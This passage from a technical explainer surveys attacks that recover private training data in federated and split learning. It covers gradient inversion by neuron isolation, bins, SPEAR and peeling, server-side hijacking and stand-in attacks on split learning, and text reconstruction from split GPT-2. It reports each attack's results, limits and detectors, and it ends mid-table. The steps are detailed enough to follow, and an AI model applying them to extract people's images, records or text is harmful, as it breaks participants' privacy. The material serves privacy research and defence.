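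A batch is harder because the client sends an average over all its examples. Add a second record, (0.6, 0.1, 0.3), for which c is 0.2. The two weight gradients add up to (0.04, −0.18, −0.30) and the two bias gradients to −0.2. The ratio is now (−0.2, 0.9, 1.5), which is twice the first record minus the second. Averaging instead of adding would halve both gradients and leave the ratio unchanged. In general, the ratio is a blend of the records, with proportions that add up to 1 but can be negative. If all real values lie between 0 and 1, this blend can't be a real record, but others may look plausible.

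### Neurons that fire for one example

When an example gives a ReLU neuron a negative z, the activation's output and slope are both zero, so the example adds nothing to the neuron's gradient. If only one example in the batch gives a positive z, the sums have a single term and the division returns that example exactly.

Boenisch, Dziedzic and colleagues (2021), in *When the Curious Abandon Honesty*, showed that this often happens by accident. They used batches of 100 images and a first layer of 1,000 neurons with ordinary random weights. A passive server recovered 20–22% of the images from ImageNet and 20–26% from CIFAR-10, but only 4–6% from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Over 30 passes through the data, the share recovered rose from 5% to 17% on MNIST and from 23% to 27% on CIFAR-10, whereas search attacks usually do worse as training goes on.

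An active server can make these accidents much more common. In Boenisch and colleagues' trap weights method, the server makes a random half of each neuron's weights negative and the other half positive, then shrinks the positive ones slightly. Pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so the negative terms usually outweigh the positive ones and the neuron does not fire for most images. Each neuron has its own random pattern, so different images trigger different neurons. On ImageNet, the share of active neurons that fired for just one image rose from 4.4% to 51.4%. The share of images recovered rose less, from 21.8% to 45.7%, because several neurons often isolate the same image. On film reviews, trap weights raised recovery from 25% to 65% of a batch of 100, but only from 13% to 26% of a batch of 200.

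*Robbing the Fed* (Fowl, Geiping and colleagues, 2021) isolates examples by subtraction. The attack gives every neuron in the layer the same weights, which might measure an image's average brightness, and varies only the biases, so each neuron fires for images brighter than a different threshold. Two neurons with neighbouring thresholds fire for the same images except those whose brightness falls between the thresholds. Subtracting one neuron's gradients from the other's leaves only the contribution of the images in that bin, provided the later layers treat the two neurons alike, which the server can arrange. If the bin holds one image, division recovers it. To space the thresholds well, the server has to know roughly how brightness varies in the client's data.

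Fowl and colleagues placed 128 bins in front of a ResNet-18 and recovered most of a batch of 64 ImageNet photographs almost perfectly, with an average PSNR of 75.75 decibels. They also tried a single narrow bin, which adds only about 1% to the network's parameters and is meant to capture one image. They used it to recover a photograph of a minibus from the averaged gradient of 16,384 images. The copy was exact to machine precision, and the licence plate was legible. They calculate that if the server matches the bin's width to the batch size, it can expect to recover an image from about one in four batches, however large the batches are. A very large batch therefore makes any particular image unlikely to leak, but it doesn't stop the server from collecting images.

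In a network that starts with convolutional layers, the server has to insert a fully connected layer at the front or set the earlier layers to pass the image through unchanged. Boenisch and colleagues consider a layer with identical weight rows inherently detectable, but Fowl and colleagues argue that a server could shuffle the bins, hide them among ordinary neurons, and let the layer train normally until the server attacks.

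### What isolation cannot reach

Geometry limits how many records a server can isolate, whatever weights it chooses. A neuron's boundary, where z = 0, is a flat cut through the space of possible inputs, and the neuron fires for everything on one side. If each record were a single number, such as an age, a cut could separate the youngest or oldest person from everyone else, but nobody in between. If each record were a pair of numbers, the batch would be points on a sheet of paper. A straight cut could separate one point from the rest only if that point were a corner of the convex hull, the shape made by a rubber band stretched around all the points.

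Diana, Nusser and colleagues (2025), in *Cutting Through Privacy*, used the expected number of corners to limit the number of records that isolation can recover. For n random records of d values each, the number grows no faster than

- n^((d−1)/(d+1)) if the records fill a ball evenly,
- (log n)^(d−1) if they fill a cube evenly,
- (log n)^((d−1)/2) if they follow a normal distribution.

In all three cases, the share of the batch that isolation can recover shrinks towards zero as the batch grows. For records with three values each in a ball, the number of recoverable records grows like the square root of n, so a batch 100 times larger exposes only about 10 times as many records. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, which raises the exponent to 0.9993, so the limit hardly matters at realistic batch sizes. The limit mainly protects tables with few columns. Diana and colleagues add that real images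 occupy only a small part of the space of possible pixel values, so the true limit for images may be lower than the formula suggests.

The limit applies only to attacks that need a neuron to fire for only one record. Fowl and colleagues subtract the gradients of neighbouring neurons to isolate the region between two parallel hyperplanes, which can contain a record from the middle of the batch.

### Using the whole layer at once

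A passive server can also recover a batch in which no neuron isolates anything. Dimitrov, Baader and colleagues (2024), in *SPEAR*, use the fact that all the neurons in a layer see the same few inputs. Take a layer with m neurons and a batch of b examples. Put the examples in the rows of a matrix X, and put the slopes c in a matrix C with a row for each neuron and a column for each example. The weight gradient of the whole layer is then

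G = C·X

Every row of G is a weighted sum of the same b examples, so G has rank at most b, meaning at most b of its rows are linearly independent. A standard factorisation quickly finds two matrices L and R of the right shapes with G = L·R. But infinitely many such pairs exist, because (L·Q)·(Q⁻¹·R) equals G for any invertible b × b matrix Q. The attack has to find the one Q for which L·Q = C and Q⁻¹·R = X.

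ReLU makes this possible because, in an untrained network, each example leaves about half the neurons inactive, so about half the entries of C are zero. A wrong Q mixes the columns of C, which removes most of the zeros. To find one column of Q, the attacker picks b − 1 rows of L at random and solves for the direction whose product with each of those rows is zero. If some example left all the corresponding neurons inactive, the direction is usually right, and multiplying L by it gives a column in which about half the entries are zero. Otherwise the column has few zeros and the attacker discards the direction. After finding b good directions, the attacker uses the bias gradients to set their scale and then calculates X.

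On four image datasets, including photographs of 720 × 720 pixels, Dimitrov and colleagues recovered 99% of batches of 20 exactly, apart from rounding errors, in under three minutes per batch. On smaller ImageNet photographs, their reconstructions averaged 124 decibels, compared with 19.6 for the *Inverting Gradients* search, even though the search had the correct labels and a prior for images and SPEAR had neither. But the chance that all b − 1 chosen neurons are inactive for one example roughly halves with each extra example, so the running time grows exponentially with batch size. With 200 neurons, the success rate fell from 99% at batches of 20 to 63% at batches of 24.

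*SPEAR++* (Bakarsky, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2025) replaced the random draws with dictionary learning, a family of methods for finding sparse patterns in data. The attacker starts from a random direction and adjusts it step by step so that the resulting column has as many near-zero entries as possible. With 1,000 neurons, the attack recovered every batch of 65 almost perfectly, 41% of batches of 100, and none of 150. With 4,000 neurons, it recovered every batch of 150. For batches of 210, it recovered 7% or 77%, depending on the optimiser used to adjust the direction, so the limit on batch size comes partly from the search method.

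SPEAR++ also worked on FedAvg updates, where search attacks perform poorly. Clients with 150 images made 15 passes over them in batches of 30, and the attack reconstructed 92% of the sets with an average PSNR above 25 decibels. The small step size of 0.01 and the 4,000 neurons in each hidden layer favoured the attack, but the result shows that several local steps are not a reliable defence for this kind of network.

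Both versions need a batch smaller than the number of neurons and smaller than the number of values in each input. Images easily meet the second condition, but a table with a dozen columns meets it only if the batch has fewer than a dozen rows.

### Peeling a batch

An isolated example is useful to the attacker beyond its own content. Once the server knows the example, it can work out what that example added to every other neuron's gradient and subtract it. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi (2026), in *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*, built an attack on this idea. In each pass, the server

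1. divides the weight gradient by the bias gradient for every neuron, which gives a list of candidates;
2. tests which candidates are real examples and which are blends;
3. calculates the gradient contributed by the real ones and subtracts it from what the client sent;
4. starts again with the remainder, until no new example appears.

Suppose one neuron fires only for image 1, a second for images 1 and 2, and a third for images 2 and 3. Isolation alone recovers only image 1. Subtracting image 1's contribution from the second neuron's gradient leaves image 2, and subtracting image 2's contribution from the third leaves image 3. Luby transform codes, which the paper's title refers to, use the same procedure to rebuild a file from an incomplete transmission. Peeling also overcomes the convex-hull limit, because removing the outermost records turns some inner ones into corners.

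The test in step 2 is essential because subtracting a blend would corrupt everything that follows. The server runs the candidate through its own copy of the network and calculates the bias gradient that the candidate would have produced under each possible label. It compares these values with the bias gradient at the neurons that yielded the candidate. A real example matches exactly under its true label and a blend never matches, so the server also learns the label and knows which reconstructions are correct without having the originals.

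Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi tested the attack on a two-layer network with 1,000 neurons in the first layer. The client took part in one round of FedSGD, and the calculations used 64-bit arithmetic. The table shows the average share of a batch that a passive server recovered from a network with ordinary random weights.

| Dataset | Batch of 64 | Batch of 128 | Batch of 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 99.7% | 94.7% | 17.5% |
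| CIFAR-100 | 100% | 100% | 24.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 99.4% | 66.6% | 21.5% |
| HARUS (phone motion sensors) | 100% | 47.5% | 11.5% |
| MNIST | 48.4% | 1.7% | 0.2% |

The ImageNet results are far better than those of Boenisch and colleagues, who passively recovered roughly 22% of a batch of 100 with a layer of the same width. They are also better than those of SPEAR++, which failed on batches of 150 at that width and recovered fewer than half of the batches of 100. The researchers describe recovery at batch sizes up to 128 as 94–100% on image benchmarks, but at 128 only ImageNet and CIFAR-100 reached that range. Recovery on the other five image datasets ranged from 88% down to under 2%.

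The weak MNIST results probably come from a shortage of starting points, because peeling needs isolated examples to subtract. In Boenisch and colleagues' passive experiments, fewer than 1% of active neurons fired for only one image on MNIST, compared with 4–5% on ImageNet. Even when peeling starts well, it can stop before recovering the whole batch. In one batch of 256, successive passes recovered 17, 18, 13, 10 and 3 examples, for a total of 61, and then no more. The first images recovered were atypical, darker than the rest, because they trigger neurons that seldom fire. People whose records are unusual may therefore be at greater risk than the average suggests.

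An active server can keep peeling going for longer. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi adjust the biases so that some neurons fire for very few examples and others for progressively more, in proportions that suit the decoding. When the server set the biases using a separate batch of similar data, it recovered 98.7% of CIFAR-10 batches of 350 and all of the sensor records in batches of 512. Without such data, it recovered 98% of ImageNet batches of 300.

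These experiments favored the attacker. They added no noise to the gradients, and both the division and the matching test depend on exact values. Networks usually train at 32-bit precision or lower, and rounding errors might build up over repeated subtractions. The passive tests used an untrained network. The researchers leave FedAvg and convolutional first layers to future work.

### Tables and convolutional networks

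Peeling needs one round, but a server that can contact the same client repeatedly can get past the convex-hull limit another way. In a 2025 attack by Diana and colleagues, the server sends the client a series of models whose neurons make parallel cuts through the data. Each round halves the slices that contain records, until they are narrower than a preset width. The attack perfectly recovered batches of up to 4,096 records. But if two records are so close together that they end up in the same slice, the server can't tell them from a single record and reconstructs a blend of the two.

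*No More Guessing* (Diana and colleagues, 2026) presents a verifiable attack that tests whether each slice holds at most one record. Subtracting neighbouring neurons' gradients gives a vector for each slice, which is the sum of the records inside it, each multiplied by its own factor. In the next round, the server cuts the slice into thinner ones and gives the network's last layer new random weights, which changes the factors. If every thinner slice holds at most one record, the new vectors are scaled copies of those records, and some weighted sum of them equals the old vector. If two records share a thinner slice, their proportions have changed, and no weighted sum gives the old vector. The test is correct with probability 1 under the conditions of the paper's theorem, mainly that no record in the slice is a weighted sum of the others.

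The attack was tested on 2,048 records from ACS Income, a table of American census data, using a three-layer network with 1,000 neurons in the first layer. It recovered every record in 11 rounds, confirmed them all in the twelfth, and produced no false ones. The 2025 attack was slower and, more importantly for income data, produced false records. It took 20 rounds even with the ideal slice width, which a real attacker would not know, and after four rounds it had nearly 1,000 correct records mixed with about 430 false ones.

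The attack requires the client to compute its gradient on the same records in each of a dozen rounds. A hospital or bank that takes part throughout could easily do this, but a phone that the server selects at random might appear only once. Diana and colleagues did not test the attack against privacy defences.

Convolutional networks usually have a fully connected layer near the end, so division recovers the activations entering that layer instead of the image. *ARES* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs the image from those activations without changing the architecture. The server gives the first convolutional layer random weights, sets the other convolutional layers to pass their input through, and uses Fowl and colleagues' bins in the fully connected layer to separate the examples.

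The last step is to recover the image from its activations, even though ReLU has erased some of them and there may be fewer activations than pixels. Gong and colleagues do this by exploiting how well images compress. In the discrete cosine transform, which JPEG also uses, a photograph has only a few large coefficients, and the rest are close to zero. They use Lasso, a standard method, to find the smallest set of coefficients that accounts for the activations. Like the smoothness term in gradient matching, this is a generic prior and requires no sample of the client's data.

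On a four-layer convolutional network, ARES reached an average PSNR of 104.9 decibels for ImageNet batches of 32, 90.7 for 64 and 41.6 for 256. Fowl and colleagues' attack scored between 14.9 and 16.6 in the same tests, but it ran without the extra front layer that it had when it reached 75.75 decibels. The comparison therefore shows the advantage of ARES only when the server can't change the architecture. Clients could still notice the altered parameters, since most of the convolutional layers do nothing and the fully connected layer has identical rows.

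| Attack | Server | Network it needs | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trap weights | Active | Fully connected ReLU layer first, or earlier layers that pass the input through | Non-negative inputs if there are earlier ReLU layers |
| Brightness bins | Active | Fully connected ReLU layer, which the server can insert | Rough knowledge of how one measurement varies |
| SPEAR and SPEAR++ | Passive | Fully connected ReLU layer first | Fewer examples than neurons, and than values per input |
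| Peeling | Passive or active | Fully connected ReLU layer first | One FedSGD step; a classifier with cross-entropy loss |
| Verifiable attack | Active | Fully connected ReLU layer first | Same records over several rounds |
| ARES | Active | Convolutional or fully connected network with a built-in fully connected layer | Data that compresses well |

The passive attacks in the table are exact only for networks that begin with a fully connected layer, a design common for tabular data. Dimitrov and colleagues applied SPEAR to VGG16, an older convolutional network, by recovering the inputs to its first fully connected layer almost perfectly and then searching for images that would produce them. With batches of 16, this gave an LPIPS error of 0.362, compared with 0.562 for a search using the gradient alone. That is still far above 0.1, which Du and colleagues treat as the limit of recognisability.

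## Recovering inputs from the activations sent in split learning

Some attacks on federated learning first recover a layer's activations from the gradient and then search for the image that produced them. In split learning, the client sends each example's activations directly, so the server doesn't have to separate the examples from an average. But the server still lacks f_c, the client's part of the network, and the attacks differ mainly in how they compensate for not having it.

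### Why activations reveal the input

The client's layers can protect an image only by discarding information about it, and the early layers of an image network need not discard much. ResNet-20, a standard network for colour images of 32 × 32 pixels, takes 3,072 numbers as input. Its first block of layers outputs 16 maps of 32 × 32 values, or 16,384 numbers. The seventh of its nine blocks outputs 64 maps of 8 × 8 values, or 4,096 numbers. These layers therefore don't force the network to compress the image, though the server may still be unable to recover it, since ReLU sets many of the numbers to zero. Khan and Michalas cite experiments from 2020 and 2023 that found substantial information about the raw data in such activations.

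Zhu, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Passive Inference Attacks on Split Learning via Adversarial Regularization*, tested ResNet-20 at double and half its usual width. The wider network, which has more maps per layer, leaked more despite its greater complexity because it sent more numbers about each image. The narrower one was harder to attack, and at the seventh block it sends only 2,048 numbers, fewer than the image contains.

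Giving the client more layers, the usual advice, makes the activations more abstract, so they contain less information about individual pixels, but it also adds to the client's computation, which split learning is meant to reduce. *Unleashing the Tiger* (Pasquini, Ateniese and Bernaschi, 2020) argues that depth doesn't fix the underlying problem, because a neural network is a smooth function that another network can learn to invert. The paper calls splitting the network a form of security through obscurity, because the protection comes from the server not knowing f_c rather than from f_c being hard to invert.

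### Hijacking the client's training

An active server can control how f_c is trained, so it does not need to work out what f_c is. The client trusts the server to compute the returned gradient from the agreed task. Pasquini and colleagues' feature-space hijacking attack (FSHA) replaces this gradient with one that trains the client's layers as the encoder of an autoencoder. In an autoencoder, one network (the encoder) turns an image into a list of numbers, and another (the decoder) turns the list back into the image.

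The server needs a public dataset of the same kind as the client's, such as other photographs of faces. It needs no labels, and it doesn't have to know the client's architecture or even the task. It trains three networks of its own: an encoder f̃, a decoder, and a discriminator D. The discriminator gives each set of activations a score between 0 and 1, and learns to score the encoder's activations near 1 and the client's near 0. Whenever the client sends a batch of activations f_c(x), the server

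1. passes some public images through its encoder and decoder, and adjusts both so that the output is closer to the original images;
2. adjusts D to tell the encoder's activations from the client's more reliably;
3. computes the loss log(1 − D(f_c(x))) and sends the client the gradient of this loss instead of the real one.

The loss in step 3 falls as D's score for the client's activations rises towards 1, so the client, by following the gradient, changes its layers until D classifies their output as the encoder's. The server can then pass the client's activations through its decoder to obtain the private images.

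The server needs the discriminator because it can't run the private images through its own encoder, so it can't train the client to match the encoder's output for each image. It can only make the client's activations similar overall to the encoder's. In principle, the two sets of activations could overlap while individual images were mapped to the wrong activations, and the evidence that this doesn't happen is experimental.

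Pasquini and colleagues split a residual network at four depths. The attack gave accurate reconstructions after about 1,000 training steps on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothes), about 2,000 on Omniglot (handwritten characters in 1,623 classes), and 3,000 on CelebA (celebrity faces). A deeper split slowed the attack but made very little difference to the final error. The server can also prolong training as long as it needs, since clients rely on it to report the model's performance.

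The public images don't have to match the private ones closely. Attacking CelebA with public images from UTKFace, which covers a wider range of ages and ethnicities, worked almost as well as using other CelebA images. With CelebA as the public set and UTKFace as the private one, the attack recovered images of infants and greyscale photographs, neither of which appear in CelebA. When Pasquini and colleagues removed one digit from the public part of MNIST, the error on that digit was usually only slightly higher than on the others. Zero was the exception, though the reconstructed zeros were still accurate. The decoder therefore does more than return typical public images, which was the weakness of some generative attacks on gradients.

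Keeping the labels private, as in the U-shaped arrangement, doesn't stop the attack. The server sends arbitrary values to the client's last layers, ignores the gradient that comes back, and continues as before. To recover only one attribute, the server can replace the decoder with a classifier. Such a classifier identified the gender of the people in the photographs with over 90% accuracy, in fewer steps than full reconstruction. Because clients send their activations separately, the server can always link the data it recovers to a particular client.

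### Detecting a hijack from the gradients

Hijacking spoils the model the clients wanted to train and leaves traces in the returned gradients. In honest training of a classifier, examples with the same label tend to produce similar gradients because they push the network towards the same answer, whereas the loss in FSHA doesn't contain the labels. Fu, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Focusing on Pinocchio's Nose*, built a detector called Gradients Scrutinizer that uses this difference.

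The client, which knows its own labels, computes the cosine similarity between each pair of gradients in a batch. It separates the pairs with the same label from those with different labels, and then measures

- the gap between the average similarity of the two groups, which should be larger in honest training;
- how far the two groups' ranges overlap, which should be less in honest training;
- how smoothly the two averages change from step to step, because training against a discriminator tends to be unstable.

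A formula combines these into a score between 0 and 1, and a score below 0.49 indicates a hijack. The client starts checking at the 50th step and bases each decision on a window of 10 steps. It can therefore stop well before the 1,000 or more steps that FSHA needs.

The detector is better understood as relying on a large measured difference than on a guarantee. Fu and colleagues offer a proof that a hijacking server's gradients have the same average for every class, since the label doesn't enter the loss. But the gradients also depend on the activations, which differ between classes, so the averages need not be equal. Fu and colleagues report that the detector caught FSHA and four variants designed to evade it. *A Stealthy Wrongdoer* (2024) describes a separate test on CIFAR-10, in which the detector caught FSHA early enough that the reconstructions were poor. Other defences had done less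 well. Differential privacy gave too little protection against FSHA, and Fu and colleagues found a way to evade SplitGuard, which sends the server deliberately wrong labels.

The detector needs class labels and batches in which some labels repeat, so it doesn't carry over directly to every kind of model. It also can't detect a passive server, which returns the same gradient an honest one would and runs its attack separately on the activations it has received. The client sees ordinary training and ends up with a working model.

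### Searching for the image and the layers together

A passive server has to take f_c as it is. Erdoğan, Küpçü and Çiçek (2021), in *UnSplit*, assume that it knows the architecture of the client's layers but not their parameters, and has no data of its own. The server sets up a copy f̃ with random parameters and a random image x̃, and tries to minimise

‖f̃(x̃) − z‖² + λ · TV(x̃)

where z is the set of activations that the client sent and TV is the same smoothness penalty as in gradient matching. Changing the image and the parameters together often worked badly, so UnSplit alternates. It holds the parameters fixed and improves the image, then holds the image fixed and improves the parameters, and repeats. The result is a reconstructed image and a working copy of the client's layers.

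On MNIST, with a small trained network, the mean squared error of the recovered images was 0.048 when the client had one layer and 0.098 when it had six. Using the copied layers, the server classified 97% of test digits correctly at the shallowest split, close to the original network's 98%, but only 63% at the deepest. Recovering each image took one to five minutes on a personal computer. Most attacks on gradients work best early in training, but here trained networks leaked somewhat more on average than untrained ones. Erdoğan and colleagues suggest that a trained network's output preserves more information about its input.

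UnSplit's weakness is that it must estimate both the client's layers and the input image from one set of activations. Many combinations of layers and image produce the same activations, so a perfect match doesn't mean the image is right. Zhu and colleagues ran UnSplit on ResNet-20 with four to seven blocks on the client's side and got nothing recognisable, although it took 70 minutes to nearly two hours per training step. In *A Stealthy Wrongdoer*, its reconstructions of CIFAR-10 images had an SSIM of only 0.171 at the shallowest split of MobileNet, a compact image network.

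A small amount of outside information helps an attacker a lot. Erdoğan and colleagues compared UnSplit with an older attack that runs its own images through the client's layers, something split learning doesn't allow. The older attack needed between 12 and 76 such images to match UnSplit. The later passive attacks get similar help by using data the server already has to train a stand-in for f_c.

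### Training a stand-in for the client's layers

If the stand-in behaves like f_c, the server can run its own images through it and train a decoder to recover each image from its activations. The same decoder should then work on the client's activations. The difficulty is making the stand-in similar enough to f_c without seeing any of f_c's inputs paired with their outputs.

*PCAT* (Gao and Zhang, 2023) uses the server's own layers to train a pseudo-client that imitates the client's model, f_c. Those layers have already been trained on the private data to classify the client's activations. The server attaches the pseudo-client in front of them and trains it to classify a small labelled dataset, but updates its own layers using only the client's data. To classify well, the pseudo-client has to produce activations that work with the server's layers, which pushes it towards f_c. It doesn't need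 the same architecture as f_c.

The pseudo-client is more accurate when trained during split learning than afterwards. With one example of each digit, a network trained on those ten images alone classified 51% of MNIST test digits correctly. A pseudo-client trained after split learning had finished reached 83%, and one trained alongside the real client reached 91%, apparently because the server's changing layers guided it better than the finished ones. Gao and Zhang improve the match between pseudo-client and client further by choosing images with the same labels as the client's current batch, and by waiting until the client's model starts to improve. To reconstruct an input, they train a decoder to produce a rough image, then adjust that image until its activations in the pseudo-client match the client's.

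The server's dataset can be only 0.1% to 5% of the size of the private one. But in many of the experiments it was a subset of the private data, and *A Stealthy Wrongdoer* objects that this defeats the purpose of split learning. Gao and Zhang also tested datasets that don't overlap.

FORA, the attack introduced in *A Stealthy Wrongdoer*, needs neither private images nor labels. Like FSHA, it uses a discriminator, but it lets the client's layers train normally and trains a stand-in network on the server to resemble them. FORA also uses maximum mean discrepancy, a second measure of the difference between the client's activations and the stand-in's, which compares their averages after transforming them in several ways. After training, the server fits a decoder to the stand-in and applies it to the client's last set of activations.

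The attack used 5,000 public images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for CelebA, all taken from other collections. The private networks were MobileNet for CIFAR-10 and ResNet-18 for CelebA, and the stand-in had a different architecture from either. The table shows the average SSIM of the reconstructions at four split points, from shallowest to deepest. UnSplit never scored above 0.171 in these tests.

| Split point | CIFAR-10, PCAT | CIFAR-10, FORA | CelebA, PCAT | CelebA, FORA |
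|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 0.853 | 0.926 | 0.333 | 0.485 |
| Layer 2 | 0.642 | 0.830 | 0.316 | 0.476 |
| Layer 3 | 0.291 | 0.622 | 0.164 | 0.191 |
| Layer 4 | 0.121 | 0.030 | 0.092 | 0.192 |

FORA did better than PCAT in almost every case, even though PCAT had 5% of the private CIFAR-10 images and 10% of the private faces. Neither attack recovered much at the fourth split point, so a deeper split did protect the client. The choice of public data mattered more for faces than for objects. FORA's SSIM at layer 2 rose from 0.476 to 0.777 when the public faces came from CelebA's own test set instead of another collection, while the same change on CIFAR-10 made almost no difference. FORA could also reconstruct kinds of object that the public images lacked. Its SSIM on CIFAR-10 was still 0.768 when the public images included no animals.

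SDAR, an attack by Zhu and colleagues, combines the guidance from the server's layers with discriminators. Their first version, which was close to PCAT, failed at deep splits. Its stand-in classified the server's own images well and its decoder reconstructed them well, but both had overfitted to those images and didn't work on the client's data. SDAR adds one discriminator that pushes the stand-in's activations to look like the client's, and another that pushes the decoder's output on the client's activations to look like real images. The server needs labelled images of the same kind as the private ones, but the two sets don't need to overlap.

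The main experiments used CIFAR-10 and ResNet-20. The split level is the number of blocks on the client's side, so at level 7 the client has 15 of the 20 layers. The mean squared errors below are for pixel values between 0 and 1.

| Split level | SDAR | PCAT |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0084 | 0.0237 |
| 5 | 0.0118 | 0.0337 |
| 6 | 0.0140 | 0.0382 |
| 7 | 0.0212 | 0.0568 |

For comparison, a plain grey square has an error of about 0.06 on CIFAR-10, so PCAT recovered almost nothing by level 7. SDAR's error of 0.0212 corresponds to a PSNR of about 17 decibels, far from an exact copy, but its pictures were clearly recognisable and only slightly worse than FSHA's. On PlainNet-20, a similar network without skip connections, the error at level 7 was higher, at 0.035.

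Most of SDAR's advantage comes from the discriminator on the activations. Removing it raised the error at level 7 to 0.0579, about the same as PCAT's. Removing the discriminator on the images raised the error only to 0.0234, and withholding the labels from the decoder and discriminators raised it to 0.0229. Standard SDAR assumes that the attacker knows the architecture of the client's layers, but this isn't essential, since the error was 0.0258 when the stand-in for those layers had a different design.

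SDAR's default setting favors the attacker by giving the server as many images as the client has. Reducing the server's images to 5% of the client's number raised the error only to 0.0297. On CIFAR-100, removing 10 of the 100 classes from the server's images raised it from 0.022 to 0.033. But unlike FORA, SDAR can't use public images from classes outside the client's task. When ten clients with different kinds of images took turns training, the error on Tiny ImageNet, a set of 64 × 64-pixel photographs, rose from 0.030 to 0.042.

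In the U-shaped arrangement, SDAR trains stand-ins for the client's first and last layers. The stand-in for the last layers easily memorises the server's own images, so SDAR replaces some of their labels with random ones during training, which forces the stand-in to learn more general patterns. At level 7, the mean squared error stayed below 0.025, and SDAR inferred over 98% of the private labels correctly. PCAT's label accuracy at that level was no better than random guessing. Without the random labels, SDAR's label accuracy dropped sharply, in the worst case to nearly zero.

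Zhu and colleagues also tested whether deeper splits would stop SDAR. At level 9, the client ran every convolutional layer and the server had only the final layer, with 650 parameters. The attack's error was still falling as training continued. A client that can run this much of the model has little reason to use split learning.

SDAR's results may differ from FORA's failure at its fourth split point because of the attacks or because of the networks. The two papers used different architectures and numbered their split points differently, so their results don't show which attack is stronger or how many layers would make a given network safe.

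| Attack | What the server needs | What it trains | What it obtains |
|---|---|---|---|
| FSHA (active) | Unlabelled images of the same kind | Encoder, decoder and discriminator, and the client's own layers | Images, or a chosen attribute |
| UnSplit | Architecture of the client's layers | Copy of the client's layers, while searching for each image | Images and a copy of the layers |
| PCAT | Small labelled dataset for the same task | Stand-in guided by the server's layers, then a decoder | Images, labels and a stand-in that can replace the client's layers |
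| FORA | Unlabelled images of the same kind | Stand-in that imitates the client's activations, then a decoder | Images |
| SDAR | Labelled images of the same kind | Stand-in guided by the server's layers and a discriminator, with a decoder and a second discriminator | Images, and labels in the U-shaped arrangement |

### Text from split language models

A newer use of split learning is fine-tuning large language models, which many organisations can't run on their own computers. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning*, point out that sharing the labels is especially dangerous here. A language model learns to predict the next token (a word or word fragment), so its labels are the input text shifted by one place, and a client that sends them reveals its text. The U-shaped arrangement avoids sharing the labels, but it doubles the communication, and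 the server still receives the activations.

Pre-trained language models also remove the main obstacle in the image attacks. If the client starts from a public model, the server can download the same model and use its first layers in place of f_c. Fine-tuning changes those layers, but often only slightly.

BiSR, an attack on split fine-tuning, combines the activations with the returned gradients. A trained inversion model makes a first guess at the text, and a search then refines the guess until it would produce both the activations and the gradients the attacker observed. *What Gradients Add to Text Leakage in Split Language Models* (Politis and Pappas, 2026) used a simpler attack to measure how much the activations and the gradients each contribute.

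They split GPT-2, a small language model with 12 layers and 124 million parameters, after its third or sixth layer. The private data was 256 passages of 32 tokens each from Wikipedia. The attacker was passive, had 32 public passages, and held either the public version of the client's layers or the client's own fine-tuned version. To reconstruct a passage, it

1. fits a linear map from activations to token embeddings, using the public passages;
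2. applies the map to each of the client's activations and lists the 32 most likely tokens;
3. replaces half of that list with tokens that the gradient suggests, if it has the gradient;
4. builds the text from left to right, running each candidate through its copy of the client's layers and keeping the two partial texts whose activations match best.

The gradient helps because the loss at each position depends on the next token, so the gradient there contains information about that token. Step 4 works well because text, unlike an image, is made of discrete tokens from a fixed vocabulary, so the attacker can test a candidate directly instead of adjusting a guess gradually.

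The table gives the percentage of tokens recovered, and the percentage of passages recovered with every token correct.

| Split after | Attacker's layers | Tokens, activations only | Tokens, with gradients | Passages, activations only | Passages, with gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 3 | Public | 97.39 | 98.29 | 43.13 | 55.51 |
| Layer 3 | Fine-tuned | 97.81 | 98.72 | 51.41 | 66.13 |
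| Layer 6 | Public | 94.20 | 97.38 | 13.71 | 37.77 |
| Layer 6 | Fine-tuned | 94.81 | 98.27 | 20.23 | 58.55 |

With the public layers and a split after layer 6, the gradients raised the share of tokens recovered by 3.17 percentage points and nearly tripled the number of perfect passages. Perfect passages increased much more because one wrong token makes a whole passage imperfect. If mistakes were independent, 94.2% accuracy per token would give about 15% perfect passages of 32 tokens, and 97.4% would give about 43%. To check that the improvement came from the gradient's content, Politis and Pappas gave the attacker the gradient of a different passage. The attacker then recovered 93.9% of tokens, slightly fewer than with no gradient.

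The count of perfect passages is a poor measure of safety. It depends heavily on length, since even an attacker who gets 97% of tokens right would almost never get several hundred in a row right. It also excludes passages whose only errors are ones a reader wouldn't notice. With a split after layer 6 and the public layers, the attacker got the first token wrong in nearly half of its reconstructions, and in about a third of those cases the only difference was a leading space.

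The attacker recovered at least 94% of tokens from the activations alone in every setting, and the client sends activations whenever it uses the model, not only in training. The public layers were almost as useful to the attacker as the fine-tuned ones, possibly because the client fine-tuned on only 128 passages, so its layers probably stayed close to the public version. Longer fine-tuning might make the public layers less useful, and larger models might leak either more or less than GPT-2.

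Without gradients, the attacker recovered only about three percentage points fewer tokens when the split moved from layer 3 to layer 6. In a second experiment, Politis and Pappas had the server train only a run of consecutive layers, and rounded everything that crossed the split to 8 bits. Runs that started after the third layer leaked a fraction as much as runs that started earlier, but worsened the model's predictions several times as much. The attack on the text in that experiment used only the linear map, without the step that tests candidates. With that step and without the rounding, the attacker had recovered over 97% of tokens at the same depth.

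## Recovering labels from the gradients returned in split learning

The party that holds the inputs can be an attacker as well as a victim. In the advertising example, the media platform (the feature party) may try to find out which users bought something from the advertiser (the label party). The advertiser keeps purchases secret, but they affect the gradient that the platform gets back for each user.

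### Why the gradient depends on the label

Let z be one user's activations, and let h(z) be the single number that the advertiser's layers compute from them. A sigmoid turns this number into p, the predicted probability of a purchase. As in iDLG, the slope of the cross-entropy loss with respect to this output is the prediction minus the label, p − y, where y is 1 for a purchase and 0 otherwise. By the chain rule, the returned gradient is

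g = (p − y) · ∇h(z)

where ∇h(z) lists the slopes of h with respect to each activation. Both p and ∇h(z) are the same whatever the label is, so the label matters only through the factor p − y. This factor is p for a user who didn't buy and −(1 − p) for one who did. The two possible gradients for any user therefore point in opposite directions.

Here is an invented example with four users and two activations each:

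| User | Bought | p | ∇h(z) | Returned gradient | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
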